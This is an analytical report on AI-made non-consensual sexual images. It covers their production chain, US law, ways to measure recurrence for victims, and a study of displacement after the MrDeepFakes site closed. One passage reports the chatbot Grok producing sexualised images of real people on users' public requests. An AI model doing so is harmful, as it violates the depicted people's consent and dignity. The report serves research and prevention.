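# Non-consensual synthetic sexual images: why removing individual producers does not stop them, and what reduces recurrence

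## What is non-consensual synthetic imagery, and how is it produced and spread?

Non-consensual synthetic imagery consists of sexual images or videos of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. They are usually made from an ordinary photograph, such as a profile picture or yearbook portrait. Newspapers often call them "deepfake pornography". Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that campaigners object to this name because "pornography" suggests that the person agreed. The practice came to public notice in December 2017, when Reddit users ran face-swapping software on pictures of famous women. That software took skill to use, but people without such skill can now make these images in minutes with nudifiers, which are apps, websites or chatbots that turn an ordinary photo into a nude or sexual image.

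Governments and companies have mostly responded by removing images, accounts, websites, or producers (the people who make the images). The images often return. Someone may post the same file again (re-posting) or make a new image of the same person (re-creation). A measure that prevents one can fail to prevent the other, depending on which stage it targets between the original photograph and the viewer.

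### Where the definition stops

Ding and her co-authors count three acts as abuse: making the image, distributing it, and threatening to do either. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a U.S. federal law of May 2025, is narrower. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Making an image and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act. The Act covers a "digital forgery", an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one, so it excludes obviously fake images.

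Realism may not be the right test. Many tools stamp their output as fake, but Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, argue that the people depicted suffer anyway. They cite a study of public attitudes in which labeling such videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong.

The line between sexual and non-sexual images is also unclear. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had generated an image. They confirmed 1,526 cases in which users asked for intimate images of a real person and got them. More than half of those requests were for more revealing clothes or a sexualised costume, and 42.2% were for removing clothes or baring more of the body. When three researchers separately labelled a sample of 200 conversations, they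 agreed substantially but not completely on what counted as a request for intimate images (0.725 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Consent was even harder to establish. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and the researchers could not check this.

Leaking real images is a related abuse, as when a man publishes a video that he and a former partner made together. The number of real files is limited and the victim may know which ones exist, whereas a single public photograph is enough to make any number of synthetic images. US law treats the two separately. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists seven offences, divided by whether the image is authentic or forged and whether the person shown is an adult or a minor. A 2022 federal law lets victims sue over authentic images, but the National Association of Attorneys General, in *Congress's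 Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, describes its application to forgeries as unsettled.

Sexual material depicting children is a separate legal category. In the United States, any sexually explicit depiction of a minor is illegal regardless of consent, so investigators can check new files against databases of known illegal material. Ding and Suresh point out that a similar database for adults is much harder to assemble, because a sexual image of an adult doesn't show whether she consented to it. Some intimate images of minors used to fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, and Global Child Exploitation Policy, in *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, credits the Act with closing that gap. However, the same tools are used to make synthetic sexual images of adults and minors. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites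 reports since 2023 from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries of students using nudifiers on their classmates, with at least 600 victims identified.

### Who is depicted, and with what effect

The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Nineteen of the 20 nudifier websites studied in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) advertised undressing women or the nude female form, according to an article on the study from the computing association USENIX. In the conversations on X, the classifier that Fontana and colleagues used labelled 80.9% of the people depicted as feminine in appearance, and 85.9% of the conversations concerned a single person. The 2019 undressing app *DeepNude* could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

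Whether most victims are famous depends heavily on the source studied. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, gathered 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos posted over 41 days in early 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make such material. By their count, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The classifier used for this count was correct on 88% of a small test set. About three quarters of the 16,876 requests on the board concerned people who were not famous.

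Part of this jump is due to the venue. The best-known earlier site, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities as targets. Medeiros and colleagues, who studied a different 4chan community in the second half of 2025, labelled 6,098 posts as requests for images of celebrities and 190 as requests for images of private individuals. Neither proportion represents the web as a whole, but the board that Cui's team studied does show what people request when the rules let them name anyone. Newer methods have also widened the choice of targets, since they need only one photograph of a person, while adapting a model used to take around 20 clear ones.

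Some people request these images of people they know. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), researchers describe forum users asking for images of girlfriends, former partners, sisters and cousins. One poster wanted pictures of a teacher to get her fired. Another planned to post a fake nude in a woman's group chat when he thought she was at her most unstable. The researchers conclude that control and humiliation drive much of the demand, alongside sexual gratification.

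Most of the evidence on harm concerns image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes leaked real images. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) reports that 22.6% of 16,000 people in one survey had experienced some form of it, most commonly by a partner or former partner. It also reports that victims suffer anxiety, stress and depression and come to mistrust strangers. For synthetic images, Ding and Suresh list mental and physical harm, damaged reputations, financial costs and broken relationships. Women also withdraw from online life for fear of becoming targets, so the harm extends to people who have never been depicted in such images. Schools in Australia and South Korea have let students remove their photos from the yearbook.

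### One invented case, through five layers

Suppose Elena, a physiotherapist, has a photo of herself at a friend's wedding on a public profile. Mark, a former colleague with a grudge, sees an advertisement for a nudifier, pays a few dollars by card and uploads the photo. He posts the result to a group chat of people who know them both. Someone in the chat copies it to a pornographic site and puts Elena's name in the title. Different people control each of the five layers in this chain: model, tool, intermediary, hosting site and user.

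The nudifier runs on an image model, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue finds that such tools typically use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can filter sexual material out of the training data and test for misuse before release, but cannot recall the copies afterward. Platforms that offer models for download can refuse versions adapted to produce sexual images of a particular person. Elena would struggle to complain to either the developer or the platform, because nudifiers rarely disclose which model they use.

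The operator of a nudifier tool could refuse photos of other people, but the business depends on accepting them. Stopping the tool therefore falls to prosecutors, regulators and courts, who must first identify the operator. Of the 181 nudifier sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed, 144 had hidden the owner's details in the domain registration. One of the busiest had company registrations in both England and Belize and terms of service governed by Estonian law. The researchers also found clusters of sites that appeared to share an operator, so a court order against one address may leave the operator's other sites running.

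Mark would not have found or paid for the nudifier without intermediaries, the companies that tools and sites depend on. A social network sold the advertisement, a payment firm moved the money, and a web host kept the site online. Each could refuse the business. Between April and July 2025, more than 600 identical advertisements for nudifiers ran on Facebook and Instagram for users in the UK, although Meta, which owns both, had committed to act against such promotion. Most visitors to the largest nudifiers, however, come directly or through a search engine. Even if Mark's receipt shows a card payment, the card company may not see that the money went to a nudifier, because some sites pass a "pay by card" purchase through a cryptocurrency intermediary.

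The fourth layer is wherever the image is stored. A mainstream platform can delete it when Elena reports it. The operator of a site dedicated to such images has little reason to, so the pressure shifts to the companies that keep the site running. MrDeepFakes, for example, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Removing the image from the group chat is harder. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company behind it cannot see the file, and Elena depends on a member to tell her that the image exists.

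The last group is the users, in this case Mark and everyone who views the image. Police can charge Mark where the law allows it, and his employer can discipline him. The viewers are harder to deal with, and any of them can save the file and repost it months after the other copies have gone.

One company can run several of these layers. Fontana and colleagues describe the older process as four steps: find a tool, supply a photo, generate the image in private, then publish it somewhere else. A user who asks Grok for the image in a public reply on X does all four at once. The same company runs the model, the tool and the site, and could stop the image at any of the three.

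### The map of eleven technologies

Ding and colleagues give a finer breakdown. From more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, journalism, company policies and statutes, they identified 11 categories of technology that help people create and spread such images, and sorted them into five roles.

| Role | Categories of technology | Examples | Matching layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces | Image collections scraped from the web; Stable Diffusion; nudifiers | Model, tool |
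| Distribution | Distribution channels | Social networks; dedicated sites | Hosting site |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores | Forums where makers trade advice; Google Search; Instagram advertisements | Mostly intermediary |
| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms; critical service providers | GitHub, Hugging Face; Cloudflare, Amazon | Intermediary |
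| Monetisation | Payment processors | Card companies; cryptocurrency | Intermediary |

They argue that lawmakers, companies and campaigners each target only one or two of these categories and use inconsistent terms, so nobody can compare or combine their efforts. They call the result "whack-a-mole" because when one image, model or app is taken down, another soon replaces it. They find this narrow focus in US law. Only five of the 63 state laws on such images, which span 44 states, explicitly apply to technology companies or tools, and nearly all the rest apply to individuals who create, solicit or share the images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to platforms, so it addresses only distribution. Laws aimed at the same technology also differ. Tennessee's applies to tools designed to make such images and Arkansas's to tools that have been used to make them, so a purpose-built nudifier that nobody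 has used yet could be illegal in Tennessee but not covered in Arkansas.

The second part of the argument, that the images return because efforts to stop them are scattered, is harder to establish from a map. The map shows which technologies are involved, but not how much each one contributes or how quickly it can be replaced. If every part is easy to replace, even a well-coordinated campaign against all eleven could fail, but if one part is scarce, a single company's refusal might help considerably. Ding and colleagues leave these "ripple effects" to future research.

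### Producer, requester, tool operator, site operator

The map also leaves out people, and "removing the producer" can mean several things depending on who is removed. Mark is both requester and producer because he wanted the image and made it himself. Nudifiers have made it cheap to be both. The USENIX article puts their average price at $0.64 an image, while a commissioned video on MrDeepFakes cost $87.50 on average, though the two aren't directly comparable because video takes more work. On the 4chan board, the requester and producer are usually different people. A requester posts a photo, and a producer with the hardware and skill may reply. Cui and colleagues found that 61 producers who used a consistent name had posted about a fifth of all the material there.

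Arresting one of those 61 removes a supplier from many requesters at once. Arresting Mark removes one of the nudifier's many customers and does almost nothing for other women, but it might matter more to Elena than closing any website, because he is the person most likely to make another image of her. Shutting down the nudifier's operator cuts off every customer on the same day but deletes none of the images they have already made. Shutting down the pornographic site's operator takes Elena's picture off that site, but Mark keeps his copy and the nudifier stays open.

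Others in the chain may never handle an image of a victim. Medeiros and colleagues describe "educators", who write guides and answer beginners' questions, and "promoters", who advertise nudifiers, often on Reddit. Of 71 named 4chan users who began by chatting or asking and later posted images of their own, 40 had first exchanged messages with an educator. This is only an association, and some of the 40 might have learned without help. Named users were also a small minority, since more than 95% of posts were anonymous. Except in the few states with laws on the tools themselves, US law mostly targets people who create, solicit or share the images and the platforms that host them, so it may not cover an educator who posts only instructions.

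## What would count as reducing recurrence for a victim?

Suppose Elena reports Mark's picture and the pornographic site deletes it the next day. A few months later a court closes the site, and a researcher who monitors such sites finds fewer images online than the year before. The figures for files removed, sites closed and total images online have all improved, but Mark may have made three more pictures of Elena in the meantime and sent them to the same group chat. Only tracking whether sexual images of her are made or shared again would measure recurrence for Elena.

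Counts of removed files, counts of closed sites and total volume dominate public reporting because platforms, prosecutors and researchers can collect them without following any victim. A platform removes more files when it works harder, but also when people post more, so a rising count could mean either. A count of closed sites gives a forum with thousands of members the same weight as an abandoned one, and it doesn't show where the members went. Total volume is closer to what victims care about, but a few heavily depicted celebrities can account for most of it. If a site held 5,000 videos of one actress and one of Elena, deleting every video of the actress would cut the volume by more than 99.9% but leave Elena's video online.

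### Appearances, days online and exposure

Anyone counting Elena's reappearances has to separate re-postings, including lightly altered copies such as a cropped version, from re-creations. A platform can recognise a file it has already removed, but it has nothing to compare a new image with. If the count mixed the two, a measure that stops every re-posting could look useless because Mark keeps making new pictures.

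The number of appearances is half of the measurement. The other half is how long each one stays up:

exposure = appearances per year × average days online

The table applies this to a victim whose images appear three times a year and stay online for ten days each time. A day with two copies online counts twice.

| Situation | Appearances per year | Average days online | Exposure days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
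| Starting point | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Sites remove images faster | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Fewer appearances, same removal speed | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Two copies removed within a day, one never found | 3 | 122 | 367 |

Faster removal cuts the victim's exposure by 24 days, or 80%, which is more than preventing two of the three appearances would. But her abuser still targets her three times a year, and each time she has to find the image and report it. A study would need to record both days of exposure and number of appearances to show that she was exposed for less time but targeted just as often.

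A one-day search can mislead. If her three appearances do not overlap, a researcher who looks for her images on a random day has about an 8% chance of finding one before removal speeds up, and less than 2% after. An audit based on such searches would show a large improvement even though nobody had stopped making or posting the images. Median removal time can also mislead. In the last row, the typical image comes down within a day, so a platform could truthfully report a median of one day while one forgotten copy accounts for nearly all of the victim's exposure.

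Exposure doesn't measure who sees the images or how afraid the victim is. An hour in a group chat of Elena's colleagues might hurt her more than a month on a page that nobody visits, and her fear can persist when nothing is online. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, an Australian interview study by Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), one woman said, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." A fall in exposure is good evidence that a victim is better off, but it doesn't fully measure her recovery.

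### When activity moves elsewhere

Closing a site or a tool may simply send its users to another one. The displacement ratio measures how much of the activity moved:

displacement ratio = activity gained elsewhere ÷ activity lost at the target

A ratio of 0 means that no activity moved elsewhere, so the whole loss at the target is a real reduction. At 1, other places gained as much as the target lost, so the total has not changed. Above 1, there is more activity than before, as might happen if news of a closure attracted new users to the alternatives. A negative ratio means that activity elsewhere fell too, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

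The method comes from work on street crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a guide for American police, gives an invented example in which crimes in a target area fall from 200 to 100 while crimes in a neighbouring area rise from 100 to 150. Half of the crimes removed from the target area have moved to the neighbouring one, so the ratio is 0.5. In a second neighbouring area crimes fall from 75 to 50, so the net reduction across all three areas is 75.

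These simple counts assume that nothing else changed in the meantime, which is a poor assumption for a technology that is spreading quickly. The guide therefore adds a control area that the police did not touch. To combine all three, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a formula by the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson:

total net effect = (Rb × Ca/Cb − Ra) + (Db × Ca/Cb − Da)

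R is the target area, D the area where activity might move, and C the control area, each measured before (b) and after (a) the police action. The fraction Ca/Cb is the change that would have happened anyway. Suppose crime in the control area grew by 20%. Without the action, crimes in the target area would have reached 240, so the action prevented 140. The first neighbouring area would have reached 120, so only 30 of its crimes are displacement. The net effect across the two areas is 110 crimes prevented. Accounting for background growth lowers the ratio of displaced to prevented crimes from 0.5 to 0.21, so ignoring it would have considerably underrated the action.

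This is harder to apply to synthetic images than to burglary. Police can draw a ring around a neighbourhood, but a forum's members can move to any other forum, chat channel or tool. Researchers will miss the displacement if they watch too few places, and the larger total will hide a real shift if they watch too many. Clean controls are also hard to find, because any site left open might be receiving the displaced users.

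Even a well-measured ratio describes overall activity and can hide what happens to individual victims. After a closure with a ratio of 1, the users might have lost the old archive and started again elsewhere with new targets, which would help the earlier victims but harm other people. If the ratio is 0.2, the few users who carried on might be the former partners most determined to humiliate a particular woman, and she may be no better off.

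### What victims report

The best recent count of repeat victimisation comes from *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. The survey asked respondents whether anyone had ever shared sexual images of them without consent and, if so, how many times. About 6.4%, or roughly 120 people, said yes. Most of them had experienced it more than once, with a median of two episodes. Of these victims, 26% said AI was involved in at least one incident, though with so few people the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 35%.

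Most teenagers whose images someone shares go through a second episode. But the survey counts real and synthetic images together, and two episodes might be the same file posted twice or the work of two unrelated abusers. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had removed the first image before the second episode, so the survey cannot show whether removal helped.

Interviews give more detail than the survey but cover far fewer people. Flynn and colleagues spoke to 15 adults who had experienced synthetic sexual images or threats to make or share them, and to 10 people who had done this to others. A woman they call Ashanti wanted help in knowing that the image was gone, but "there's no guarantee that it's completely gone" once several people have it. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an earlier article on the same interviews, reports that nine of the 15 said someone had created an image of them,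 eight that someone had shared one, eight that someone had threatened to create one and seven that someone had threatened to share one. Several had therefore experienced more than one form of the abuse, but the article doesn't give the dates that would show how often an image came back.

Research on related abuse also points to harm with no clear end. The University of Suffolk's *New study highlights ongoing trauma for victim survivors of online-facilitated abuse* describes a participant whose images were still online a decade after a former partner shared them. According to NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, nude images can "suddenly, and unpredictably, turn up again", and victims may dread this even after the perpetrator's conviction. *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors*, a review of nine interview-based studies of child sexual abuse involving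 technology, found that the permanence of the images was a theme in all nine.

Much of this testimony describes the fear that an image will return, and less of it documents an actual return. The fear is reasonable, since victims can't check who kept a copy, and it is a harm in itself. But we can't use it to estimate how many times the average victim's image will reappear.

*Image-based abuse*, from Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, summarises a 2017 survey of 3,216 women and girls and 903 men that did ask victims how things turned out. Of the victims who took some action, 87% said it resolved the problem. This is more hopeful than the interviews, but only 24% of victims had acted at all, so about one in five both acted and considered the matter resolved. The actions ranged from confronting the perpetrator to moving house, and respondents decided for themselves what "resolved" meant.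 The survey also predates cheap nudifiers, so deleting the only copy of a real photo could still settle the matter.

### Why so few studies follow victims

Many victims never learn that the images exist. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, which supports adults, took 63 reports of synthetic sexual images in 2025, out of 4,390 direct contacts by phone and email. Mortimer, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, writes that this number is unlikely to reflect the real scale. People who make synthetic images often want approval from other makers, so they have no reason to tell the woman depicted. Some victims find out by accident. A South Korean teacher in *My body is not your Porn* (2026) discovered synthetic images of herself while looking through the phone of a student who had secretly photographed other teachers. One of the Australian interviewees got an email from a stranger with a link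 to the page.

Private channels hide further copies. Email, text and direct messages made up 19.6% of the locations where the helpline's clients found their images, and those are only the copies they were told about. One perpetrator in the Australian interviews had posted images of his former partner to WhatsApp groups with up to 50 members, which neither researchers nor the police can search from outside.

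Public sites are not much easier to search, because visitors can generally search by title, tag or name but not by face. Searching by name works for celebrities, whose names draw viewers, but in the 2017 survey only a third of victims said their name had accompanied the image. A woman whose picture is posted on a forum as "girl from work" would have to look through the forum by eye. This is one reason that findings about celebrities, whom researchers can find by name, may not apply well to private individuals.

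The rest of the gap comes from survey design. Most surveys question people only once. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), for example, reports on adults in ten countries who answered in mid-2023. This gives a good estimate of how many people have ever been victims, but it doesn't show what happened to them next. The questions are also not well tested. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse*, a review of 218 studies, found that 30 covered image-based abuse and that only six of the measures had been validated, meaning tested to see whether they measure what they should.

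### The strongest feasible study

A convincing test would follow a panel of victims over time and start an intervention at different times for different victims. Researchers would recruit people when they contact a helpline, a school or the police. With each victim's consent, trained staff would search the same list of sites for her images every month, so that she doesn't have to look at them herself. They would log when each image appeared, when it came down, and whether it was a re-posting or a re-creation. She would report any that reached her privately.

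Researchers would then draw lots to decide which victims receive the intervention first, such as a service that asks platforms to block their images. The others would receive it some months later and serve as the comparison until then. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. It suits a service that can't take everyone at once, since everyone eventually receives it.

The comparison group matters because victims usually seek help when the images are spreading most. Appearances would probably fall in the following months even without the service, but in a simple before-and-after study the whole decline would look like the service's effect. The identical monthly search matters because an intervention that alerts victims to new copies will uncover more of them. Unless everyone's images are searched for in the same way, the best-protected victims would seem to suffer the most recurrence.

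The panel would not have to be very large. If victims average three appearances a year and the intervention prevents 30% of them, two groups of about 50 people, followed for a year, would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the average is one appearance every two years, each group needs about 300. These figures assume that appearances occur independently, but they probably cluster, since one obsessive abuser can account for dozens. If clustering tripled the variance of the counts, the study would need three times as many people. With 63 reports a year, the British helpline alone could fill the smallest version in under two years, while the larger versions would need participants from several countries. Panels of this size are possible in related fields. Van de Weijer and Leukfeldt (2024) studied cybercrime victimisation using a survey experiment with 1,886 people in a multi-wave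 design.

Researchers can't randomly assign arrests or new laws, but they can sometimes use differences in timing. A law may take effect in one state a year before it does in a neighbouring state. Police may identify two producers in the same month but arrest one much sooner, so the other's victims can serve as a comparison group. A site closure is harder to study because it affects all the site's victims on the same day, so the comparison has to come from somewhere the closure did not affect, as in one study of MrDeepFakes.

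A panel would still miss victims who don't know about their images. This matters little if their share of all victims stays constant, because the comparison between groups remains fair. But if an intervention drives people from open forums into private chats, the monthly searches would find fewer images of Elena while Mark and his friends went on sharing them. A partial check would be to ask a random sample of the public for permission to search for their faces, then count how many appear in images they didn't know about, though this would still miss images in private chats.

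## What happened when the site MrDeepfakes closed?

MrDeepFakes, which grew out of an earlier removal, was the largest public site for synthetic sexual videos until it closed in May 2025. Two Princeton researchers then measured activity on three other sites. Their study is the closest thing to a controlled test of what happens when a major hub disappears.

### A ban and its replacement

Reddit's r/deepfakes, the forum that brought these images to public notice in late 2017, lasted about two months. It had more than 91,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it on 7 February 2018, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*, which cites BBC News. Twitter, Pornhub and the image host Gfycat had announced their own bans in the week before. Reddit told Vice that it had rewritten its rules on "involuntary pornography" and would ban communities that focused on it (*Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit*,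 2018).

MrDeepFakes opened eight days after Reddit banned r/deepfakes. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues compared the two forums in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023). From January 2020 to August 2021, MrDeepFakes averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of the number r/deepfakes received in its busiest month, January 2018. On these figures, the ban cut public activity by about nine tenths, and the effect lasted at least three and a half years. But January 2018 was unusual because press coverage was sending curious readers to Reddit. The count also leaves out groups on Discord and Telegram, and videos uploaded to MrDeepFakes outside its forum.

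Requests for paid videos grew over the same period, from about seven a month on Reddit to 70 on MrDeepFakes in August 2021. Timmerman and colleagues partly blame the breadth of Reddit's ban. About half of the threads on r/deepfakes were technical questions, and when Reddit removed them along with the sexual videos, people who only wanted help with the software had to find it elsewhere. The project page of a popular face-swapping program linked to MrDeepFakes eight times. Many members came to see the site as the only place that would not ban them.

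In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) counted 42,986 videos on the site in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The researchers could identify 3,803 people in the videos, mostly actresses and musicians. The ten most depicted appeared in 400 to 900 videos each, while more than 40% of those identified appeared in only one. Of the 1,880 accounts that had uploaded anything, 657 had supplied over 95% of the videos.

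The site's moderators enforced its celebrities-only rule loosely. Of the 1,942 most depicted people, 271 fell far below the site's threshold for fame, including 38 Guatemalan newscasters whom two users had put into more than 300 videos. One buyer asked for a video of someone he said was his partner and thanked the seller for delivering it within a week.

The forum was also a marketplace. Han and colleagues counted 830 paid requests, 94.7% of which received a public reply, typically within 16 hours. Requests had more than tripled since 2021. Members also answered four out of five technical questions, so beginners could get help.

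### The closure

On 5 May 2025 a notice replaced the site's homepage. "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently," it read, according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The notice added that the site had lost data and would not relaunch. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and the president signed it on 19 May.

The timing suggests that the provider left because of the Act, but nobody has confirmed this. Bellingcat (2025), an investigative outlet working with Canadian and Danish journalists, offers a different explanation. Its reporters had recently contacted the man they believed to be a key figure behind the site, and the site closed soon afterward. The Ontario College of Pharmacists has since referred a pharmacist for a disciplinary hearing on the allegation that he operated the site or posted to it. The college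 had not set a hearing date as of July 2026, so the allegation remains unproven.

One explanation attributes the closure to lawmakers and the other to journalists. Either way, if the notice is accurate, the site closed because one supplier stopped serving it, after it had survived seven years of hostile publicity.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the closure's effects on three other sites where people share such images. They collected 48 weeks of posts from these sites, from November 2024 to September 2025. They withhold the names of two to avoid sending them visitors.

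Website A, a forum for sexual images, has 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes, where each thread is usually about one named person. Website B is an image board whose users tag each post with categories such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities". The third source is 4chan's adult request board. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts there and judged 86.1% to be requests for synthetic sexual images. Most seemed to be about private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

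To allow for changes that would have happened anyway, the researchers used the synthetic control method, which economists developed to judge policies that affect a single place. Each site also has sections for ordinary pornography, which the closure should not have affected. The method mixes these sections into a stand-in for the section under study:

expected posts = w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …

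The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A computer picks the weights that bring the mixture closest to the real section's weekly counts before the event. The same weights then give an expected count for every week afterward, and the gap between the real and expected counts is the estimated effect.

Suppose a section for synthetic images receives 1,000 posts a week before the event, while two ordinary sections receive 800 and 1,200, which also average 1,000. If the ordinary sections later receive 900 and 1,300, their average gives an expected count of 1,100 for the synthetic section. If its actual count is 1,500, the gap is 400 posts a week. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 500. The real calculation must match about 25 weekly counts at once, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

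To find out whether chance could produce gaps of this size, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the event had affected that one. This is called a placebo test. For every section they computed a ratio:

ratio = average squared gap after the event ÷ average squared gap before it

A section gets a high ratio if its stand-in matched it closely before the site closed and poorly afterward. The p-value is the section's rank by this ratio divided by the number of sections compared. If the section for synthetic images ranks first of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, the lowest possible with 27 sections.

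The researchers dated the event to 28 April, the day of the House vote. Over the following 23 weeks, they counted new posts and, where users have account names, newly active contributors (people who had not posted in the previous two months).

| Site | Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
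| Website A | Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B | AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B | AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B | Fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B | Celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan | Adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

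The gap on Website A is about half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole period. On 4chan it is about a third, and in Website B's AI category about a tenth. Only the "Celebrities" section on Website B had fewer posts than expected, and the placebo test gives no good evidence that this was more than chance.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the approaching law moved activity to other sites and did not reduce it. The table supports part of this, because none of these sections shrank noticeably. At least one should have if the two events had deterred people in general from making and sharing these images. But a rise elsewhere doesn't prove that the activity came from MrDeepFakes.

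### Did the closure cause the increase?

The increase on Website A began too early for the closure of MrDeepFakes to have started it. Posts there rose above the stand-in in mid-March, about seven weeks before the closure. The researchers suggest that people were anticipating the American law or reacting to the UK's Online Safety Act, which gave sites until 16 March to assess their risk of hosting illegal content.

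They then repeated the calculation with 16 March as the starting date. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts and 103 contributors a week, but the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635. They conclude that their result does not depend on the exact date. The higher ratio also means that a break in March fits the section far better than one in late April, because the weeks of drift no longer worsen the match before the break. The closure may have added to the growth on Website A but cannot have started it.

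The 4chan data have a different problem, because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and it came back three days before the House vote. Other 4chan boards are a fair comparison only if every board recovered at the same pace, and people who had saved up requests during the outage may have returned faster than people who only browse. But a backlog should clear within a few weeks, and the gap is averaged over 23 weeks.

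The p-value for 4chan is 0.10, the lowest this test can produce with only ten boards to compare. That is still above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the evidence is weak.

The 4chan gap is also smaller than it looks because the count includes every reply. Threads on the board averaged about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts a week is about 280 extra threads, or about 240 requests for synthetic images if 86.1% of those threads were such requests.

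Website B gives the weakest support. Its "AI-generated" category covers anything made with AI, including pictures of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" category, for pictures altered to look like someone else, is closer to non-consensual synthetic imagery, and it grew no faster than expected. Users choose the tags themselves, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some may have stopped using the "Celebrities" or "Fakes" labels while posting the same material. Adding the three categories together would not show whether this happened, because one post can carry several tags.

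The stand-ins could be flawed as well. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers real intimate images, and some of the ordinary sections probably contain pictures that people shared without permission. If the Act deterred those posters, the stand-ins would fall and the gap would widen even with no increase in synthetic images.

The House vote and the closure came a week apart, so the researchers had to treat them as one event. The two could have had opposite effects, with the law persuading some producers to stop and the closure sending others to look for a new site. Han and colleagues found a hint that a law might matter to the most committed producers. In early 2024, when members asked about a possible federal ban, one staff member replied that it would be a chance to quit without feeling guilty.

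The study cannot show what enforcement would do, because its data end in September 2025 and platforms did not have to remove images on request until May 2026. Website A also appears to ignore removal requests and offers no formal way to make one. Website B, which generally complies with such requests, had a much smaller increase. This difference would be consistent with people preferring sites that do not remove their posts, but two sites are too few to establish it.

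### More growth than displacement can explain

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro give a lifetime total of 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes, which allows a rough estimate of the displacement ratio. Spread over the site's seven years, the total comes to a loss of about 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained 737, so the ratio is

737 ÷ 134 = 5.5

Even if every lost post had moved to Website A, those posts would account for only 18% of its gain, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere.

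This calculation understates how much displacement could explain, because it uses a lifetime average that is lower than MrDeepFakes' posting rate when it closed. The researchers take the total from Han and colleagues, whose data end in November 2023, so it covers less than six years and averages about 163 posts a week. The site was growing quickly, and if its final rate was three times the average, in line with the growth in requests, it lost about 490 posts a week and the ratio falls to 1.5. For a ratio of 1, the site would have needed 737 posts a week, or about 38,000 a year, and all its producers would have had to move to Website A. That yearly figure is nearly as high as the total number of videos the site had by November 2023.

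However, an upload to MrDeepFakes was a finished video, while a post on Website A can be a single picture or a link, so a producer who moved could easily post more often than before.

Counting people avoids this problem but still leaves more newcomers than MrDeepFakes had producers. Website A gained an extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks, or more than 2,500 in total, although anyone who stopped for two months and came back would count twice. Only 1,880 accounts had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by November 2023. But the site also had about 611,000 registered forum accounts, most of whose owners had never uploaded a video. If one in 240 of them started posting on Website A, that would account for the whole increase. The newcomers therefore cannot all be MrDeepFakes producers, but they could be its former viewers.

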